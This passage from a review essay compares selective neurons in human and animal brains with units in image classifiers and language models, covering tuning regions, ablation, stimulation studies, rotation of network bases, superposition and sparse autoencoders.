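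In region-based coding, a cell responds to any picture that falls inside its region of feature space, whether or not the pictures there belong to one category. This differs from axis-based coding, in which a cell's firing rises steadily along one direction in that space, as in the monkey face cells that Chang and Tsao recorded.

Cao and colleagues found a tuning region for 89 of the 874 cells, about 10%, compared with the 5% they took as chance. A region alone is weak evidence that a cell responds to visual features. Pictures of dogs lie close together on the map, so a cell that responds to the concept of a dog will have a region too. Cells that respond to several kinds of object are more informative. For 45 of the 82 such cells, all the preferred kinds lay in one region, which suggests that these cells respond to visual features the objects share.

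Pictures that the network puts in an unexpected place can separate the two explanations. One photograph from the "apple" category showed a room with pictures of apples in it, and the map placed it among the chairs. A cell that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph, but not to the other apple pictures. The cell could have been responding to visual features or to the idea of a furnished room, which both the photograph and the chairs would bring to mind.

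The team next tested whether a region found with one set of pictures predicts responses to another set. In the 22 cells whose region contained pictures from the second set, those pictures evoked stronger responses than pictures outside the region. The effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. A one-sided test gave p = 0.04, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.08.

Tuning regions were also somewhat related to memory. In a separate experiment, 40 patients saw 100 pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen from a mixed set. They recognized pictures inside a cell's region more often than pictures outside it, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of the difference remained when the team compared only pictures that a model rated as about equally memorable. The experiment does not show that the cells cause the better memory, but it links a cell's tuning to what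 the patient later recognizes. ResNet and CLIP have no memory to compare with this.

Wang's team had already looked for region-based coding in VGG-16, using maps made from the network's own layers. In two of the fully connected layers, 25% and 37% of the multiple-identity units preferred people who were next to each other on the map. The team takes this as a sign that networks and brains share a mechanism for recognizing faces. However, the team made the map from the units' own features, so it was bound to reflect what they respond to. The patients' cells played no part in making the map, so region-based coding is more surprising in a cell than in a unit.

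### What the critics object to

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to faces in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, which drew more criticism because of its subject. Using the 500 celebrity photographs and a map based on VGG-16, they argue that some cells in the region where concept cells occur group people by how they look, not by what the patient knows about them. If that is right, an image network could in principle reproduce the grouping. A cell that responds to two people because the patient remembers them together would have no counterpart in a network that has only seen their faces.

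| | Face study | Object study |
|---|---|---|
| Cells recorded | 2,082 in 12 patients | 1,204 in 15 patients |
| Showings of each picture | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion for a preferred person or kind | 2 standard deviations above the average response to all 50 people | 1.5 standard deviations above firing before the pictures appeared |
| Cells that preferred several people or kinds | 102 | 82 |
| Of these, cells whose preferences all lay in one region | 42 | 45 |

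Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the face study showed each picture only once. The object study did the same, whereas Quian Quiroga's team showed each picture six times in 2005. The face study partly makes up for the single showings by using ten photographs of each person, so a preference for a person rests on ten responses. The outline of a tuning region is less certain because it depends on responses to individual photographs. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also find the regions arbitrary in shape, with weak responses to many pictures inside them and strong responses to many outside. Single showings would produce some of that scatter even if the regions were real.

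Another objection is that the criterion for a response was weak. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe it as two standard deviations above baseline, meaning the cell's firing before a picture appears. The object study used a baseline, but the face study compared the response to each person with the average response to all 50 people. The objection still matters, because among 50 random values from a bell curve, at least one lies at least two standard deviations above the average about two times in three. The face study therefore relied mostly on its first test, which checked whether a cell responded differently to different people. One unselective cell in twenty passes that test by chance. Cao and colleagues applied it to 1,577 cells, so chance alone could produce up to 79 of the 155 identity cells they report. The excess is large enough to show that such cells exist, but a reader cannot be confident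 about any single one of them.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that the responses came too late to be visual, at 438 milliseconds, but that figure is for cells that preferred a single person. The cells with several preferences in one region, on which the claim about visual features depends, responded at 264 milliseconds, and cells whose preferred people were connected in meaning responded at 387 milliseconds. This order fits the view of Cao's team that the region-coding cells work at an earlier stage. But the last visual area in monkeys responds at roughly 100 milliseconds, so a response at 264 milliseconds leaves time for memory to contribute.

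The hardest objection to answer is that people who look alike often have other things in common. Five of the patients rated how closely they associated each pair of celebrities and how similar the two looked, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Cao's team sorted 62 cells by whether the people each cell preferred looked alike, were associated with each other, or both. In 16 cells they only looked alike, in 6 they were only associated, in 21 both were true and in 19 neither was. Either kind of similarity could explain the responses of the 21 cells. The 16 are better evidence for visual grouping, provided the ratings captured the associations that mattered to the patient.

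Unfamiliar faces provide a stronger test because a patient knows nothing about a stranger. The team used celebrity faces to identify the cells' tuning regions, then showed some patients photographs of strangers. Cells responded more to strangers whose faces fell inside the cells' tuning regions. An association between two celebrities cannot directly explain this, but a stranger who looks like a celebrity may remind the patient of that celebrity. The results therefore support the idea that appearance affects the cells' responses, but they do not show that the cells respond to appearance alone.

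*A neural computational framework for face processing* reports a similar result with a feature space built from recordings in the ventral temporal cortex, a visual region on the underside of the brain. Cells in the medial temporal lobe responded to regions of that space too. If the finding holds up, such regions cannot be just a product of how VGG-16 arranges faces.

### Predicting one cell from a whole layer

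Many claims that networks resemble the brain rest on another method, regression. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and predict a cell's firing rate from the outputs u₁ to uₙ of all n units in a layer:

predicted rate = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant c to make the predictions as accurate as possible on some of the pictures, then test the formula on the others. They need this test because, with thousands of units in a layer, the formula has enough weights to fit the responses to a few hundred pictures almost perfectly, even if those responses are random.

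A good prediction shows that the layer contains the information that drives the cell, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that any single unit behaves like the cell. Suppose a cell's firing rate is the sum of 100 unrelated units that vary equally. Regression can predict the cell perfectly, yet the cell's correlation with each unit is only 0.1. A good prediction also does not show that the units are natural parts of the network. If we replace two units with their sum and their difference, ordinary regression predicts the cell exactly as well, because it can recover the original two. Regression would therefore work equally well with units that each respond to one person and with units that mix many people.

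To support a claim about single neurons, researchers would have to match each cell with one unit using some of the pictures, then check whether the pair still respond similarly to the rest. Wang's team compared populations and the shares of selective cells and units, and did not report this test.

In the object study, Cao's team tried to predict each cell's response from a weighted sum of ResNet's features, as axis-based coding implies. The predictions were better than chance for only 3.2% of the cells, fewer than the 5% expected by luck. Information that a network and a patient's brain both extract from a picture may therefore reach the hippocampus in a form that a weighted sum does not capture. Noise from showing each picture only once would also make prediction harder.

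### Edge detectors in networks and mice

Findings about artificial networks can suggest what to look for in the brain. Interpretability researchers have described units in image networks that respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other only coarse variation, as where a furry animal stands in front of a blurred background. They called these units high-low frequency detectors, because brightness changes at a high frequency across areas of fine detail.

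Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found cells with a similar preference in mice without setting out to look for them. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, where visual information first reaches the cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses, then used it to synthesize 20 images for each cell, as different from each other as possible, that should all excite it strongly. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. On average, the images evoked 75% of the response to the cell's best image, not far below the 85% the network had predicted.

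The images showed that, for many cells, one part of their patch of the visual field has to contain a particular pattern, while the other can contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding's team calls this bipartite invariance. For 77% of the cells, the preferred detail was finer in the texture part than in the fixed part. The team also ran pictures of birds through the network, with the birds and backgrounds replaced by stripes. The network predicted that 99% of the cells would respond most to a picture that contained an edge between bird and background. For simulated cells of the classic kind that respond to stripes at one angle, the figure was 25% or less.

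In its discussion, the team draws the parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggests that both systems may use this preference to find the boundaries of objects. The parallel supports the response claim for a simple visual feature, but it supports the computation claim less strongly, since the study did not test whether the network units also tolerate shifts in the textured part but not in the other part. A common cause is also plausible, because objects in photographs are often in focus against a blurred background. A system that learns from such images could develop this kind of detector in more than one way.

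In a separate dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of the synapses between the cells, Ding's team found that receiving cells were on average more invariant than the cells that sent them signals. This may be part of how the brain builds invariance. The increase was 0.16 on the team's scale for connected pairs, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. Convolutional networks have a similar arrangement, in which later units combine the outputs of less invariant ones. But the difference between connected and unconnected pairs was small, and all the connected pairs came from 19 sending cells.

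*Letting the neural code speak* applied automated labelling to cells in the monkey's visual system and argued that earlier studies may have missed the images that excite cells most. Ding's mouse data also give some support to this argument. The network predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million pieces of natural photographs would excite a cell as strongly as the synthesized images. At that rate, 5,100 randomly chosen pieces would contain an average of 0.3 such images per cell.

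Describing cells and units in the same words can make them seem more alike than they are. If a language model describes both a monkey's cell and a network's unit as responding to "curved edges", the two may still respond differently to many pictures of curved edges. Testing both on those pictures would show how similar their responses are.

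## What happens when cells or units are switched off or driven

A neuron can respond to one thing and nothing else without contributing to behavior. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, illustrate this with an imaginary machine that weighs its customers, checks their blood sugar and takes other measurements, then uses a neural network to serve each of them pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output controls only a small light that turns red for pie, green for salad and so on. A researcher recording from that output would find that it reliably signals the meal, but disconnecting it would not change what any customer is served.

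Thomas and French accept that brains may contain grandmother cells, and describe three ways such cells could connect to the rest of the brain. Dead-end cells fire for your grandmother but send no signals to anything that affects behaviour. Bottleneck cells carry nearly all the signals that let you greet her, so losing a few of them would stop you recognizing her but not other people. Integrated cells work alongside a larger population that also represents her and can do the job alone, so losing them would have little or no effect. Thomas and French think the integrated arrangement is most likely.

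A recording would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch the cells off, or drive them, and observe what the person or animal does. In an artificial network, the usual method is ablation, setting a unit's output to zero or to its average and measuring what changes.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units in a network are also the most important. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They scored each unit's selectivity with the formula (a − b) / (a + b), which Gale's team later applied to AlexNet. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the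 network did on images it had not seen in training.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Morcos's team concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and might even harm a network. They warned that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

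Other experiments in the paper suggest that networks that generalize well rely less on single units than networks that memorize. Networks trained on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new photographs withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

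Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for the categories that the network had to name. A unit that responds only to snow would get a low score if snow appears in many categories. They point out that their results may not hold for units selective for such features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing single units affects accuracy on each category. They trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place and found a unit that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points.

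A unit can be unimportant on one measure and important on another because overall accuracy is an average over the 365 categories. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one category by 50 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou's team also confirmed Morcos's result in their own network, where removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they found that it reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected category. A unit that is active for only one category contributes little to the other 364, so removing it mainly harms that category.

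The loss in the worst-hit of 365 categories exaggerates the typical effect, because some category has to come last. But chance does not explain a loss as large as 50 points, or why the worst-hit categories match the pictures that activate the unit.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. To avoid the bias that comes from choosing and testing units on the same images, they ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups of them on different images. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

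| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other places (guessing gives 50%) | Naming the place among all 365 (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network therefore relies almost entirely on 20 units to recognize ski resorts, and removing them hardly affects its recognition of other places. Bau's team found the same pattern across all 365 categories. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced the network's accuracy on that category to 53.0%.

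The network relies on a combination of units to recognize ski resorts. These units detect things that also appear in other scenes, so they are not grandmother cells for ski resorts. If each of the 365 categories relies on 20 of the 512 units, a unit serves about 14 categories on average. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a recognizable object tended to be important for many categories, while units important for only one were harder to interpret.

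### What removing one unit at a time can miss

Ablation can also make useful units look useless. Suppose a later unit detects a bus whenever at least one of two earlier units is active, and both are active for every bus. Removing either earlier unit changes nothing, but removing both makes the network miss every bus. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that such redundancy can make single-unit results misleading. They cite a 2018 study in which Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos's finding for single units but, after removing many units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity helps. Redundancy may also be why Wang's team could remove all the single-identity units from a face network with little loss of performance.

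Ablation is also limited because it tests a finished network. It can show that the network uses a selective unit, but not that the network had to develop one to do its task well. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that reduced selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. It suggests that selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how a network works.

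*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. A selective unit in a finished network may therefore be left over from a stage when selectivity helped the network learn. If so, ablation would correctly show that the network no longer needs the unit.

### Selective units as stand-ins for brain regions

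Some regions of the human visual cortex respond most to one kind of picture, such as faces, scenes, bodies or words. Researchers find these regions by using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to scan people as they look at a standard set of images. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard test of this kind to look for selective units in 35 artificial networks. They found such units in all the trained networks but in none of the untrained ones.

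They then compared the units with nine such regions in eight people, using 515 other pictures. The median correlation between different people's brain regions was 0.71 for the overall response and 0.47 for the finer pattern of activity. The medians between units and brain regions were 0.56 and 0.21, and no network reached the level of agreement between people. Some differences were systematic. The brain's main face region responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and its scene region responds less when there are people in the scene, but the units showed neither pattern.

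Dipani and Ratan Murty also ran lesion tests, and found that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of the matching brain regions. Unlike Morcos and Zhou, they tested how well a network's activity predicts a brain's activity, and did not directly test whether the network needs its face units to recognize faces. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) did test recognition, in networks that learn from images without labels. Removing the units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words caused separate recognition problems for each. Both results can be right, because a unit can matter to its own network and still respond differently from the brain region with the same label.

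### Driving units in generators and language models

Units in an image generator produce the picture instead of responding to one as a classifier's units do, so researchers can change a unit's activity and see how the picture changes. Bau's team did this with a network that draws outdoor scenes with churches. Switching off 20 units that matched trees removed more than half of the tree area from the pictures and left other objects intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the network drew the hidden part.

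Switching on 20 units that matched doors added doors to images, but only in plausible places. A door could appear in place of a window, but not on a tree or in the sky. Its size and style also depended on where the researchers activated the units. The rest of the network therefore affects whether activating these units produces a door, and a label like "door unit" describes only part of the cause.

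Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for units that turn pictures into words. They used GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and an image network trained without text. A single layer of weights, trained on captioned images, converts the image network's output into input for GPT-J, which then writes a caption. They first checked whether this layer already translates the image into words. The words closest to its output matched the image no better than random words, so the translation has to happen inside GPT-J.

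To find the units responsible, they gave each unit a score for one word in the caption, such as "horse":

score = unit's output × rate at which the word's own score rises with that output

If a unit's output is 2, and a small increase in that output raises the score for "horse" by 0.3 times the increase, the unit's own score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This roughly estimates how much the score for "horse" would fall if the unit were set to zero. The researchers then used the unit's outgoing weights to find which words it makes more likely. One high-scoring unit is most active on the part of an image that shows a horse, and makes "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

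The researchers tested the estimate by ablation. Removing up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring units lowered the probability of the caption word by 80% on average, while removing as many random units from the same layers hardly changed it. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 such units, so 6,400 is about 1.4% of the total. The result is strong evidence that a small share of the units carries the picture's content into the caption, but weaker evidence about any single unit. The researchers chose the units for their estimated effect on that word, so a larger drop than for random units was likely. They also removed up to thousands of units together, which does not show that any one of them is a horse neuron.

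The name "multimodal neuron" comes from work on CLIP, where Goh's team used it for units based on what excites them. Schwettmann's team chose units for their effect on the model's words, then checked that they respond to the matching part of the image. This evidence is more relevant to the claim about a unit's role, although the study covers only one model.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues had used a related scoring method to find units they called knowledge neurons. They gave BERT sentences with a blank in place of a fact, such as the name of a country's capital, and looked for the units that contributed most to the correct answer across different wordings of the same fact. The more active these units were, the more likely the model was to give the fact. The team also tried to update or erase particular facts by changing the units without retraining the model.

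Units are called "knowledge neurons" because of their effect on the model's answers, which is a better basis for the label than a list of the passages that activate them most. But an effect on an answer does not show that the unit stores the fact. A model can produce "Paris" after "the capital of France is" because the words often occur together. If the model says "Rome" after someone edits a unit, the edit may have changed its belief about France or only how it completes that phrase. One way to tell is to ask about things that follow from the fact, such as which city the French president works in.

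Niu and colleagues found in 2024 that methods for editing facts in a model could also change how it handles certain points of grammar, which are not facts about the world. They argued that the edited parts of the model hold complex patterns of wording and meaning, but that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. On their account, the edits do change the model's output, but it is a mistake to call what they change knowledge.

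### Cells left out of an analysis

For brains, Thomas and French rely partly on an earlier study by Thomas and two colleagues, which used recordings from 219 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of a monkey that was distinguishing pictures of trees from pictures of other things. A computer program identified which kind of picture the monkey had seen from the cells' activity, with an average accuracy of 83%. Leaving out the 57 cells that responded only to trees or only to other things made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 cells that responded to both, though more to one than the other, made the program much less accurate.

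Removing the selective cells from the data showed that they added little information to the sample, but it did not show whether the monkey could do without them. The cells were also poor candidates for "tree cells", since none responded to every picture in its preferred category. Thomas and French suggest that each responded to too few pictures to cover the whole category.

Thomas and French also argue from patients with brain damage. If a small group of cells were essential for recognizing your grandmother, damage to that group should leave you unable to recognize her but still able to recognize everyone else. They know of no such case. A review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge found that the loss affected broad categories, most often living things, and never a single familiar thing. The argument assumes that the cells for one person lie close together, as cells with similar preferences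 do in the visual cortex.

Neighbouring concept cells in the hippocampus typically respond to unrelated things, and by Waydo's estimates, millions of cells respond to each familiar person. An injury small enough to leave a patient's other memories intact would therefore miss most of the cells that respond to their grandmother. The lack of patients who have lost only their memory of their grandmother is good evidence against a tight cluster of essential grandmother cells, but weak evidence about whether concept cells do anything.

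### Electrical stimulation in patients

Doctors can pass a small current through electrodes already in place for epilepsy treatment and ask the patient what changes. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, did this in a patient with electrodes over the right side of the brain. They had used functional MRI and recordings from the electrodes to find two sites in the fusiform gyrus that respond selectively to faces. The sites were half an inch apart, according to Medical Xpress' *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters perception of faces, study finds* (2012). When the researchers stimulated these sites, faces looked distorted to the patient. Faces looked normal when the researchers only pretended to apply a current (sham stimulation) and when they stimulated two nearby electrodes that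 were not selective for faces.

The controls make this good evidence that activity in the region affects how faces look, at least in one person. A later study with more patients, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, had less clear results. It covers 52 stimulated sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only with real current and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because limited time and equipment at the bedside kept them from running a well-controlled experiment.

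Stimulation also affects regions beyond the site where the current enters. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes stimulating four face-selective regions in turn in a single patient. Each time, face-selective activity fell in distant regions too, including some on the other side of the brain. When stimulation makes a face look distorted, the cause could therefore be changes anywhere in this network.

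These experiments acted on patches of visual cortex containing many cells, and none stimulated or silenced a concept cell. Thomas and French wrote in 2016 that the causal role of very selective cells in behaviour "remains to be demonstrated". Quian Quiroga and others argue that concept cells help form memories, but their evidence comes from recordings and from patients such as H.M., who lost a large part of the medial temporal lobe, not just particular cells.

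A direct test would be hard with today's electrodes. A microwire that picks up a Jennifer Aniston cell usually also picks up cells that respond to unrelated things, and a current through it would drive them all. The current would also reach only a tiny fraction of the cells that respond to her. If the patient still recognized or remembered her, the cells it missed could be the reason.

### Compensation after damage

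Brief and permanent interventions can give opposite results. In zebra finches, Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song immediately disrupted singing, but that birds recovered after the same region was permanently destroyed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a warning to interpretability researchers. The sudden loss of signals also upsets the circuits that normally receive them, so brief silencing can make a region look essential when the bird can sing without it.

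Recovery can also be much faster. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When researchers briefly silenced the motor planning area on one side of the brain, activity there soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. The two sides hold the same plan and either can restore it in the other, so testing only one side would have suggested that the area does not matter.

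Artificial networks show something similar. When researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information from one word to another, from a large language model, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies from one input to the next (Rushing and Nanda 2024, cited by Hu's team). No learning takes place, so this resembles the mice, not the finches. Retraining is the network counterpart of the finches' recovery. Bau's team notes that networks can lose many units and regain their overall accuracy if developers train them further.

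In most ways, artificial networks are much easier to test than brains. A researcher can remove exactly one unit, run the same million images with and without it, then restore it and repeat the test with another unit or a hundred of them. Researchers can stimulate a patient's brain only where the electrodes lie, for a few minutes, with a current that reaches many cells, and they have no undamaged copy of the patient for comparison.

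Even when researchers can intervene precisely on a unit, they must choose what value should replace its output. Setting the output to zero can give later layers an input they rarely receive, causing damage that has little to do with what the unit normally contributes. Yet Morcos's team found that using the unit's average output harmed their networks more than using zero. A unit's measured importance therefore depends on the replacement value, just as the finches' apparent need for a brain region depended on whether researchers silenced or destroyed it.

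## Whether a single unit is a natural part of a network

When researchers remove a unit from a network, they set one number in a list to zero. A biological neuron is a more obvious thing to remove, because a membrane encloses it and separates its voltage from its surroundings. That boundary exists however anyone describes the brain. A unit has no membrane, so if it has a boundary, the boundary must come from the network's calculations. Researchers can look for one by mixing units together and checking whether the network still behaves as before.

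### Rotating two numbers

Suppose a layer of a language model holds two numbers for each word. One is 1 if the word is a noun and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if the word is plural and 0 otherwise. Now replace them with two mixtures:

A = 0.6 × noun − 0.8 × plural

B = 0.8 × noun + 0.6 × plural

This rotates the two axes by about 53 degrees.

| Word | Noun | Plural | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
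| cat | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| cats | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| (they) sing | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| (she) sings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer used to find out whether a word is plural by giving the noun number a weight of 0 and the plural number a weight of 1. With the mixtures, it needs weights of −0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. For "cats" it gets 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, and for "cat" it gets −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, as before. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 recover "noun" in the same way. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the model behaves identically on every possible text. This works for any rotation Q and any number of units. If the outputs x become Qx and the weights w that read them become Qw, the weighted sum stays the same:

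(Qw)·(Qx) = w·x

The two networks do the same thing, but only the original has a "plural unit". Neither A nor B represents a single fact about the word. B is 0.8 for a singular noun, 0.6 for a plural verb and 1.4 for a plural noun, so a researcher who recorded only B would struggle to name it. Ablation would also give different results. Setting one number to zero in the original layer erases one fact about the word, but setting B to zero damages both facts.

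### What the rectifier changes

If the layer applies a rectifier to each number before passing it on, the original numbers stay the same because they are never negative. But A is negative for "cats" and "sing", so the rectifier turns it into 0. "Sing" is left with 0 and 0.6, from which the next layer calculates 0.36 for "plural" and 0.48 for "noun", when the right answers are 1 and 0. Other weights cannot fix this, because "sings", "sing" and "cats" now all have an A of 0 and differ only in B, which is 0, 0.6 and 1.4. Their scores for "plural" should be 0, 1 and 1, but a weighted sum, with or without a bias, changes in a straight line as B grows, so it cannot rise from 0 to 1 and then stay at 1.

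In a network with rectifiers, researchers can still swap two units along with their weights, or double one unit's output and halve the weights that read it, without changing the network's output. Neither change mixes one unit with another, so the closest thing a unit has to a cell membrane is the function that the network applies to each unit separately.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer that applies a function to each unit has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network's design makes its axes special. They use the word "neuron" only for these axes. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the feed-forward layers apply a function to each unit, so there is some reason to treat those units as natural parts of the network. There is much less reason to treat positions in the transformer's running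 state, or residual stream, that way. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads it through weights and adds its results to it, and nothing singles out the individual positions. The 768 numbers that Bolukbasi's team treated as BERT's neurons are positions of this kind, while the network that contains the Spider-Man unit does apply a rectifier to each unit. Elhage's team adds that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

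### Units compared with random directions

Two early experiments had opposite results on whether features line up with units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that gave a unit its highest output with those that gave the highest output for a random direction, a mixture of all the units in the layer with random weights. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Results for AlexNet were similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activity as a whole, not in single units.

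But they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses. Bolukbasi's team later found that the strongest responses along most random directions also share a theme, so this test cannot show whether units are special.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a test that relies less on impressions. They measured the overlap between each unit's activity and about 1,200 concepts that people had marked in pictures, such as objects, materials and colours. They then counted how many different concepts had a matching unit among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The count fell by 80% when they rotated the layer at random, and it fell gradually when they rotated the layer a little at a time.

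The rotated layer held the same information, since the rest of the network could undo the rotation. How well units match concepts is therefore separate from how well the network works. The team's threshold for a match is lenient, as Gale's "bus" unit showed, but it was equally lenient before and after the rotation, so it cannot explain the drop. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that for most concepts, the best single unit matched better than the best linear combination of units from a rotated layer. This is good evidence that the units in that layer are better places to look for concepts than arbitrary mixtures, but it does not show that each unit stands for one concept.

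### Lipstick and wild boars

Many units respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives an early example of a unit in an image classifier for which a program kept synthesizing a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image it started from. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites three units that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet-50. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and the third to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

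Solinsky and Pakhomov mainly attribute such polysemantic units to rotation, since a network can store the same concepts along any axes without changing its behaviour. This explanation fits the running state of a transformer, but ResNet-50 applies a rectifier to these units, so most rotations would change what it does. They acknowledge that functions like the rectifier push networks towards giving each unit a meaning, but only partly. Elhage's team explains polysemantic units by a shortage of units, since a network with more features to represent than units cannot give each feature its own. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

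Elhage's team showed that a network can store more features than it has numbers to represent them. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

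The geometry of the pentagon explains why it matters that features are rarely active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If one feature is active with a value of 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along its neighbours gives 0.31, and reading along the other two gives −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a rectifier removes all the false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at once, each gives a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network's output indicates the wrong feature. Bowers calls this kind of confusion the superposition catastrophe. If each of the five features is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

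A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a large layer has room for many more features than units. Recovering those features is harder than storing them. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one set of weights that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A more elaborate search for the active features needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number. Because a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum, a network may be able to use fewer features than an outside program could recover from the same layer.

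Elhage's team concedes that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. The toy network's designers also chose its features in advance. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers who find a unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars can't be sure whether these are two features or one that people have no word for.

### Replacing units with learned features

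If features are directions, a sparse autoencoder can find them by learning two matrices. It uses the first to turn a layer's activity, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z, then sets all but the k largest to zero. It uses the second to turn z back into an approximation of h. Training reduces the squared difference between h and the approximation, and each position in z becomes a feature with its own direction in the layer. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders, z is 32 times as long as h. Without the limit on how many features can be active, an autoencoder could copy each unit into its own position instead of finding new directions.

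Solinsky and Pakhomov used the method to study plurals in Pythia-70M, a small language model. After "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb such as "are". When they removed the features for plural nouns and subjects, the model produced singular verbs instead. Changing the corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks words as plural and treats the singular as the default.

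Changing these features changes what the model writes, but they are not necessarily natural parts of it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, according to which autoencoders do not find a unique set of features in a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which separately trained autoencoders could find different individual features that still occupied the same subspaces. In the earlier example, two autoencoders would find the same plane containing "noun" and "plural" but draw different axes in it. Like single units, learned features may therefore be a questionable choice of axes.

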